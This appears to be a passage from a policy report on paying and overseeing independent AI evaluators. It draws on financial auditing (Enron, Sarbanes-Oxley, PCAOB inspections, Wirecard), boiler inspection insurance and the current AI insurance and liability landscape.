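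Embedding also depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, such a dispute could make other employees more cautious.

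### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

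Anthropic's October terms are more generous to METR. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, is at that level.

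A company can also hide a bad result by withdrawing before the report is published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot in which companies had no right to approve the final text but could withdraw silently at any point before they cleared their confidential information for publication. If every company with a poor result withdrew, readers would see only good results. Announcing the participants at the start would prevent this, because readers would notice who was missing.

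### Other ways to choose and pay

Several remedies reduce the client's influence, but each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer chooses and pays | The verifier answers to the person who relies on the result | Other buyers can use the result for free, and the developer can refuse access |
| A levy funds the checks | No client can withhold the fee for a bad report | Somebody still has to choose the verifier |
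| A regulator assigns the verifier, or a lottery does | Leniency no longer wins business | The verifier may lack the right skills or make too little effort |
| Verifiers can't sell advice to the companies they check | Verifiers don't soften a report to protect a larger contract | The verifier still wants the company to renew the audit itself |

Having the buyer pay the verifier works best when one buyer commissions one output, as the Australian department did with its report. It works badly when a system has many customers. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model and a $1 million audit would save each of them $300. The audit would save them $3 million in total, but no single business would pay $1 million to save $300, and each would rather wait for others to contribute. A large customer or a trade association could solve this by collecting contributions, if the developer agreed to cooperate.

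A regulator can also choose the verifier while the company pays. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" review of a financial firm, which the firm pays for. The authority can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a rule they take from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial auditing. A ban that narrow wouldn't affect Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, which makes money mainly by helping other businesses use Claude. A rule for AI would also have to cover that kind of shared business.

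### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a design for paying independent verification organisations (IVOs). All four of the authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from a guaranteed source of money. The design would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their systems are likely to need, and smaller companies pay less.
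2. An oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified. A fund administrator inside that body, with its own separate governance, collects the fees. Neither the companies nor the IVOs help to govern it.
3. The administrator divides the money into five accounts: the evaluations themselves; a reserve for retests and incidents; shared methods and new IVOs; public reporting; and administration.
4. IVOs bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An independent committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices. If several IVOs qualify, it chooses by rotation or open competition.
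5. The company can object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
6. The administrator pays in stages, as the IVO collects its data, delivers its evidence and submits its assessment. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults.
7. An arbitrator settles disputes about access. If the company disputes a finding, the administrator picks other IVOs to review it and pays them from the reserve, which neither the company nor the original IVO can block.

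The design uses central payment, as the Gujarat experiment did, and the oversight body would review a random selection of completed evaluations, much like the experiment's back-checks. But it assigns work by competitive bidding instead of at random, and it has no direct bonus for accuracy, although an IVO's past quality affects its chances of getting more work. The Gujarat results are therefore encouraging for this design but don't test it.

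### Cost, delay, expertise and capture

Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate the size of the fund. If ten frontier developers each need two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, and evaluations take 60% of the budget, the fund would need about $33 million a year, or $3.3 million per developer. That is about a twelfth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest annually. The cost is a bigger problem for small companies. If evaluating a tutoring app costs $100,000 and the app earns $300,000 a year, larger companies would have to subsidise the check or the app might disappear. The administrator also can't safely save money by setting low fees, since underpaid auditors in Gujarat skipped measurements.

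Delay is a more serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If bidding takes three weeks, objections two, contracts and security checks two, and the evaluation six, the result arrives after 13 weeks, when the developer may have already replaced the model. The committee could avoid most of this delay by assigning an IVO to each developer for a year or two in advance. The IVO could then start evaluating a new model at once, as embedded evaluators can, but the committee would have to rotate IVOs before they became too close to the developers.

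The fund has few qualified evaluators to choose from, and the pool overlaps with the AI companies' own staff. Suppose six IVOs can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. If two do business with the developer, one employs a recent member of its safety team and another is fully booked, the committee has two candidates left. The account for new IVOs should help in time, but strict conflict rules may leave some jobs without a bidder in the first years. The committee could then let specialists with a declared conflict give technical advice while somebody else writes the conclusions.

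A compulsory fee protects the fund from companies that might stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, lacks that protection because Meta funds it voluntarily. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta for future payments.

Companies could instead try to influence the people who approve the fund's budget, appoint its committee or write the standards. Publishing every bid and the reason for each choice would make favoritism easier to spot, and fixed terms would make committee members harder to remove. Kalkar and colleagues would also withhold evaluation findings from the administrator, so that it can't reward agreeable results. But the oversight body's quality reviews would still affect who gets the next job, so an IVO might soften its conclusions to please that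 body.

The danger would be greatest if the fund were the only customer for evaluations, because an IVO that offended it would have no one else to work for. Large buyers and insurers should therefore stay free to commission their own checks, and the law should give their verifiers the same access to the developer's evidence as the fund's verifiers get.

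## Holding verifiers to account: what financial auditing shows

A verifier that depends on its clients profits from leniency when the gain from keeping a client is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught. Legislators have been trying to change these three quantities for financial auditors since 2002, with mixed results.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $400,000 a year from auditing a company and $600,000 a year from advising it, and expects to keep both jobs for ten years. The company's managers want the firm to approve accounts that overstate profits, and will replace it if it refuses. Refusing would cost the firm $10 million in profit. If it approves the accounts, there is a 5% chance that somebody exposes it, which would cost $100 million in fines, damages and lost clients. The expected loss from approving is therefore $5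 million, so a firm that cares only about money approves the accounts.

| Remedy | Gain from leniency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $5 million |
| The firm can't advise companies it audits | $4 million | $5 million |
| The company must change audit firms after four years | $4 million | $5 million |
| Independent directors choose the auditor, so refusing loses the client only 40% of the time | $4 million | $5 million |
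| Inspections raise the chance of exposure to 12% | $10 million | $12 million |
| Penalties raise the loss on exposure to $250 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| An outside body assigns the auditor, and a pooled fund pays it | $0 | $5 million |

Each remedy makes honesty the better choice in this example, but each has limits. A firm with assets of $50 million can't lose $100 million, so its expected loss can't exceed $2.5 million, however large the penalty. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing AI audits, points out that an auditor becomes more expert in a company's business the longer it stays. Changing auditors loses that knowledge. The risk of exposure also deters an auditor only if it believes the risk is high enough. An auditor that thinks the chance is 2% will be lenient even when the true figure is 12%.

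### What an audit opinion promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts and are responsible for them. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under the accounting rules. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision, and auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. At a company with $200 million in pre-tax profit, the threshold would be $10 million, so a $3 million theft could go unreported without making the opinion wrong. An error below the threshold can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

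The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. Auditing standards don't quantify it, but auditors can plan their work by multiplying three risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a material error arises in the accounts and a 40% chance that the company's own controls miss it. The accounts then have a 20% chance of containing a material error when the auditor arrives. To reduce that to 5%, the auditor needs tests that miss no more than a quarter of such errors.

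Auditors check samples, so they can easily miss a small fraud. If 10 of a company's 50,000 invoices are fake and the auditor examines 60 at random, the chance of seeing any of the fakes is about 1.2%. Auditors therefore single out large or unusual transactions and ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly. They must plan their work to catch material fraud as well as honest mistakes, but forged documents and employees who collude can deceive even a competent auditor.

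Many people expect more from an audit than it provides, and take a clean opinion to mean that a company is honest and will survive. Accountants call the difference the expectation gap. In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided it into expectations that no audit could reasonably meet, duties that the standards ought to impose but don't, and existing duties that auditors neglect. Explaining audits better would help only with the unreasonable expectations. After a scandal, an audit firm has an interest in blaming the whole gap on public misunderstanding.

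In 1997 the accounting professor Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". *Auditing of AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI and argues that a regular, visible procedure can promote trust between parties with competing interests, even if it can't remove every risk. But that trust is deserved only if the procedure also finds problems.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, moved debts and failing investments into partnerships that it treated as independent. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and made millions of dollars from them. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts only if outsiders had supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, and some failed that test. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved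 the accounts every year.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, and one of them recorded that the fees might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off the Enron work.

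In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. In November it corrected its accounts back to 1997, erasing nearly $600 million of past profits, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Meanwhile, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the ruling came too late to save the firm.

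### Why Andersen's reputation didn't prevent the failure

Enron paid Andersen $52 million a year, less than 0.6% of the roughly $9.3 billion Andersen took in during 2001. A firm that weighed its whole reputation against the fees from one client should have refused to sign Enron's accounts.

Individual partners made the decisions, though, and their incentives differed from the firm's. Suppose a partner will earn an extra $1 million by keeping a client worth $50 million to the firm, with a 5% chance of an exposure that would cost the firm $2 billion. The firm's expected loss is $100 million, so it should give up the client. But if the partner's share of the damage and a ruined career would cost him $5 million, his expected loss is only $250,000, so he does better by keeping the client.

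The legal scholar John Coffee put more weight on changes in the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that investors couldn't sue auditors merely for assisting a fraud, and a 1995 act limited auditors' liability further. These changes lowered the expected loss from leniency, while audit firms' growing income from consulting raised the gain. In June 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The fine was a record for a large audit firm, but it equalled seven weeks of the fees Enron paid Andersen.

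Andersen's chief executive blamed deception, telling Congress that Enron had withheld important information about one partnership. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the firm overrode Bass on transactions he had examined.

Coffee's explanation fits the wider pattern best, because corrections of public companies' accounts rose from 92 in 1997 to 225 in 2001, and many of the companies weren't Andersen's clients. The partners' incentives help explain why Andersen in particular kept Enron as a client after its own expert had objected. *Outsider Oversight* cites 2014 research on consulting that found lower-quality audits where clients seemed willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. This is a correlation, and companies that buy more advice may be harder to audit.

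### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Four of its reforms bear on the leniency calculation:

- Auditors can't sell bookkeeping, valuations, financial software design and several other services to companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand it to another after five years. The firm can stay indefinitely, so this reduces the partner's gain from leniency but not the firm's. The new partner may also notice the old one's mistakes.
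- An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which makes it harder for managers to dismiss an auditor for being strict.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. Levies on public companies and brokers fund it, and the SEC oversees it.

Before the PCAOB existed, large audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte's review of Andersen, announced a month after Enron's bankruptcy, was favorable.

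Audit committees now take part in these checks. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The chairs said they compared their auditor's inspection results with those of peer firms, and some recommended being conservative about buying other services from the auditor. These accounts are self-reported and don't show how often committees backed an auditor against management. The audited company also still chooses and pays its auditor.

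### What PCAOB inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors review parts of the files from some of a firm's audits. Their most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, mean that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that, at one maker of consumer staples, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that certain business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 3 of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed. None of the three led to a corrected opinion.

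In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports these rates of Part I.A deficiencies:

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
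| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. But inspectors see only the auditor's files and public documents, not the company's own books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are right.

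The rates also don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose the audits they consider riskiest. They picked only 12 of the 64 Deloitte audits at random, and found no Part I.A deficiencies in those 12. By the sampling arithmetic used earlier, finding none in 12 audits is consistent with a true deficiency rate as high as about 22%.

### A drop that some observers doubt

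The fall in the Big Four's rate reflects either much better audits or weaker inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, puts the probability that chance alone caused the fall at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

According to the post, firms may have persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings, though it describes this theory as speculative. Audit firms get 30 days to contest a draft report, and the public never sees these exchanges. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports 26 February, but dated the new ones between 21 May and 22 July.

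Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. In 2025, months before the new board members arrived, the PCAOB's acting chairman said that preliminary findings showed rates falling again (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). The same outlet puts the Big Four's 2020 rate at 12%, so 8% is less extraordinary than it seems beside 2023's 26%. Rates also fell at small firms with little political influence. However, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms, were still at 34% and 33%.

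The PCAOB could resolve much of this doubt by rechecking some of the same files, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and publishing how often the two sets of findings disagreed.

### Whether inspection improves audits

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) measured whether investors trusted company accounts more once the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. The more investors trust reported profits, the more an unexpectedly good or bad result should move the share price. The researchers compared profits with analysts' forecasts and tracked share prices for three days around each announcement.

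The PCAOB began inspecting different auditors at different times, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors hadn't. After inspection, share prices moved almost 20% more in response to a given surprise. The increase wasn't concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which suggests that it wasn't just a recovery from the scandal. However, the study measures investors' beliefs rather than the accuracy of the accounts, and it doesn't compare the benefits with the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB, and Leuz had advised it.

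Two other studies looked at what auditors did. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors, and *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors open to inspection did better audits of companies listed in the United States.

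*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries about how auditors respond to inspections. Of these inspectors, 86% said that auditors frequently wrote more documentation, 64% that they frequently did more testing, and 39% that firms frequently removed weaker partners from public company audits. Inspectors have a reason to think well of their own work, but only 8% said that auditors never alter closed files before an inspection, and only 33% said that auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections. Audit quality improved less where inspectors thought such leaks were more common.

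This has happened in the United States too. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after senior staff used leaked lists of upcoming PCAOB inspections to revise the audit files due for inspection.

Together, the studies make it likely that public inspection improved audits. They don't show that inspection still works as well as it did when their data were collected, and the trend abroad is less encouraging. A survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

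### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019 (SEC, 2026).

Punishments have become rarer. The PCAOB and SEC together started 39 cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, and penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The PCAOB completed 28 cases over audits that year before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

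In November 2026 the board approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve. The board intends to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). This directs scarce staff to the worst harm. But an auditor who signs without checking may escape punishment if the accounts happen to be right, so auditors can expect to lose less by skipping the work.

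Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, as Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports. He says this could allow more inspections. But a firm could steer inspectors away from its weakest audits by rating them as safe, so the PCAOB would need to keep choosing some audits at random. The board has delayed a new standard for firms' quality controls, and in August it was about to close the office that represents investors' interests, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

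### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. EY had given Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for about a decade. Europe had adopted reforms similar to Sarbanes-Oxley, which didn't govern these audits. The European Union restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited and introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2014, and Germany set up a public audit regulator in 2016.

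The missing money was supposedly in accounts that trustees held for Wirecard in Asia. According to press reports, EY had for several years relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from a bank in Singapore. In 2019 the Financial Times published evidence of suspicious accounting, and Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported that it couldn't verify that the money existed. In June EY refused to sign Wirecard's next set of accounts.

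The failure shows that rotation and limits on other services don't guarantee that an auditor will do a basic check. The reforms may still have prevented other frauds, but nobody can count those. Some of the incentives against leniency were also weak in Germany. The law capped a negligent auditor's damages at €4 million for a listed company, and EY could keep the client for years before rotation took effect. Germany later raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. In 2023 the audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

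### Concentration, cost and paperwork

The Big Four audit about 80% of the value of companies listed in the United States. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant firms from five to four, and conflict-of-interest rules narrow the choice further. If one of the four designs a bank's financial software and another values its assets, the bank can choose only between the other two. Inspection may have added to this concentration. In an earlier study, DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left tended to do worse audits, so buyers may have lost little.

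In a 2009 SEC survey, companies that needed an auditor's opinion on their internal controls reported compliance costs averaging about $2.3 million a year. Part of that cost is the same whatever the company's size, so the burden is proportionally heavier for small companies. Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the auditor requirement in 2010.

Auditors also complain that inspections make them write for the inspector. The survey of inspectors cites interviews in which auditors described "functionally stupid" work practices. Brundage and colleagues note that PCAOB inspections have raised concerns about box-checking that could miss systemic problems. But some of the paperwork seems useful. In the survey, inspection improved a statistical measure of audit quality more in countries where inspectors reported that auditors were documenting more.

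A regulator may also hesitate to close a large auditor when so few are left. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. The US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute it in return for $456 million and other conditions, and many observers believed that prosecutors feared reducing four firms to three. If auditors know that regulators won't close them, they no longer have to fear the largest possible loss. Regulators can still ban individual partners or stop a firm from taking new clients, as Germany did with EY. These penalties are more credible because they don't force thousands of companies to find a new auditor.

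### Where the comparison with AI fails

When PCAOB inspectors criticised Deloitte's work on prices, they cited the paragraph of the auditing standard it had broken. An inspector of AI audits would often have nothing comparable to cite. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how AI systems fit together, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. More than two-thirds of the work divided the evaluation among several parties, most of which were neither external nor independent. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe research more than the audits companies buy.

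Financial auditors can also compare a company's records with someone else's. Cash in the accounts should match the bank's records, and a sale to another company should also appear in the buyer's records. EY could have exposed Wirecard by getting a truthful answer from one bank. Nobody outside an AI company keeps a matching record of every time its chatbot gives dangerous advice. False accounts often come to light when the company runs out of money, as Enron and Wirecard did, but an AI fault can do harm for years without anyone tracing it to the system. A lenient AI auditor may therefore be much less likely to be exposed than a lenient financial auditor.

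Accountants must also pass exams, gain supervised experience and hold a licence that a regulator can take away. AI auditing has no equivalent licence, so a tester who approves a dangerous system can keep working. A small testing firm may also have few assets to lose.

AI audits are in one respect easier to inspect than financial audits, because an inspector can repeat the auditor's tests on a saved version of the system and add harder ones. A PCAOB inspector can't go back and count the stock that was in a warehouse last December, and has to judge the auditor mainly by the evidence in its files. An oversight board for AI auditors could retest systems to measure how often auditors missed a fault, and could also measure how often they lacked evidence for their opinions.

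## Insuring AI work and dividing liability for errors

When a verifier passes faulty AI work, the developer can profit, but an insurer that covers losses from AI errors may have to pay a claim. The insurer therefore has more reason than most buyers to want a strict verifier.

An insurer has less reason than the public to prevent faults in AI work. It loses money only on faults that lead to claims, and many faults never come to light. Its losses also stop at the policy limit, so if a fault would do $20 million of harm and the policy pays at most $1 million, preventing the fault saves the insurer only $1 million. An insurer that wants to win customers quickly may accept a weak certificate and hope that the claims arrive late.

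### Steam boilers

Insurers have paid for technical inspection since the mid-nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* covers 1,046 explosions up to 1866, which killed 4,076 people. Munich Re, which now owns the oldest boiler insurer in the United States, reports that the country had almost one explosion every four days in the 1850s.

After a disastrous explosion in 1854, a group in Manchester formed an association to inspect members' boilers. The association offered no insurance at first, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916). A rival founded in 1859 sold insurance along with inspections, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. In Hartford's early years, a plant with two boilers paid about $40 a year for $4,000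 of cover.

By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premiums. Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Fitch warned that insurers who cut spending on inspection risked a much larger rise in claims.

The number of explosions the insurers prevented is harder to establish. Marten could assign a cause to 649 of his cases. About 60% came from corrosion, wear, faulty construction or weak internal tubes, which an inspector could look for. Another 21% came from excessive pressure or other carelessness, such as wedging a safety valve shut, which an owner could do the day after an inspection. Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurer, admitted that many of the recorded causes were probably wrong.

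The insurers' own results looked good. In 1869 one company reported slight damage to one of the 2,500 boilers in its care over a month, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But a month is a short time, and an insurer can refuse the worst boilers. Fitch wrote that inspection reduced claims relative to premiums, but did not compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones.

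He also wrote that most locomotive boilers had no insurance, yet their explosions noticeably decreased after federal regulators took control of their design, construction and inspection. Massachusetts introduced its own boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and American engineers published a national design code in 1915. Repairing thousands of dangerous defects a year very probably prevented some explosions, but these figures can't separate the insurers' contribution from that of better boilers and stricter laws.

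Most American states and cities require regular boiler inspections, and insurers' employees usually do them at no extra charge, according to the insurer Cincinnati Financial.

### What a certificate is worth to an insurer

If a policy covers one $1 million loss from a company's AI system, and the chance of that loss is 2% a year, the insurer's expected payment is $20,000 a year. If certification cuts the chance to 1%, the expected payment falls to $10,000. An annual discount of more than $10,000 would therefore cost the insurer more than certification saves it.

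A client that pays $6,000 for the certificate and gets the full discount is $4,000 better off. If the certificate costs $15,000, the client needs another reason to buy it, such as a customer who insists on one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000. If the audit reduced risk by the same amount, the savings on the premium would match its cost only if the policy covered a loss of $30 million or more.

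The discount also depends on the certifier. A careless certifier might reduce the chance of a loss only from 2% to 1.8%, which justifies a discount of $2,000. An insurer that gave the full $10,000 discount for that certificate would lose $8,000 a year on each client. It therefore has a reason to test certifiers as well as clients, for example by having its own engineers repeat some of the certifiers' work.

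### What breaks the calculation

Insurers rarely know whether a certified client's chance of making a claim in a given year is 1% or 2%. An insurer with 100 such clients has a 37% chance of seeing no claims in a year if the risk is 1%, and a 13% chance if it is 2%, so a year without claims is weak evidence that certification works. With 1,000 clients, the insurer would expect 10 claims or 20, which are much easier to tell apart. But by the time it has collected that evidence, the clients may be using new models.

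Many clients may also rely on the same model. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, and their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has a less than 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million. If they all use one model and the losses come from a single fault that hits everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

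Boiler insurers faced a small version of this problem. Fitch mentions 36 boilers that exploded together in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, but they were all in one place, and their explosion didn't make a boiler in Boston more dangerous. A faulty update to an AI model can reach customers everywhere on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims.

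Insurance can also make clients less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a human review costs the client $6,000 a year and cuts the annual risk of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. An uninsured client would pay for the review because it prevents $10,000 of expected losses. A fully insured client would save $6,000 by dropping it, and the insurer would bear the extra $10,000. Making the client pay a fifth of any loss wouldn't help, because the review would then prevent only $2,000 of the client's own expected losses. The insurer therefore has to require the review and check that it happens.

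*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends copying cyber insurance, where applicants answer long questionnaires about their safeguards and pay less if their security is good. But a questionnaire is a first-party check, since applicants report on themselves. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because its client had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The client agreed to the cancellation, but Travelers had discovered the problem only after an attack.

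The largest losses are more than any insurer could pay. An insurer with $500 million of capital can't pay $10 billion, so the harm beyond what it can pay gives it no financial reason to check more carefully. Fitch thought that predicting boiler catastrophes from past ones was like predicting earthquakes, and he recommended the best possible inspection instead. Governments have sometimes shared such risks. Each American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, operators share the cost of larger accidents, and federal law limits their total liability to roughly $16 billion.

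### The market in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers have responded to these problems by excluding AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies. One of Berkley's exclusions applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

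Other policies cover AI errors but cap the payout at a small amount. In May 2025 a broker at Lockton told the Financial Times that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Many older policies don't mention AI. If an accountant has professional liability insurance of this kind, it may cover a careless report whether or not AI wrote it, but neither the accountant nor the insurer can be sure until somebody makes a claim.

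A few companies sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla. Armilla assesses a client's AI system before covering it, and the policy can pay for legal claims if the system later performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

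Under that condition, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, as expected, can harm a customer without triggering the policy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Armilla said its policy would have covered a loss like that only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

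AIUC ties its insurance to its AIUC-1 standard. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, announced that it had obtained insurance for its agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Such arrangements would be a good test of whether certification reduces losses. But insurers quote each client separately and seldom publish prices or paid claims, so outsiders can't check whether certified clients pay less or make fewer claims.

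Developers of the largest models have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. A month earlier Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a $300 million policy would cover only a fifth of that.

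### Who may have to pay for a defective output

Several parties can be liable for the same error, and a court may divide the loss among them. The rules differ between countries, but claims usually take these forms:

| Party | Why it may be liable | Common obstacle to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its model was defective, or it made a false claim about the model | Its contract limits damages, or the fault came from how the deployer used the model |
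| Deployer | It gave a customer a harmful output or used the system carelessly | The customer can't show that the output caused the loss |
| Professional who signed the work | They promised to use reasonable skill | The injured person wasn't their client |
| Verifier | It checked carelessly or made a false statement | Its contract limits damages, or the injured person had no contract with it |

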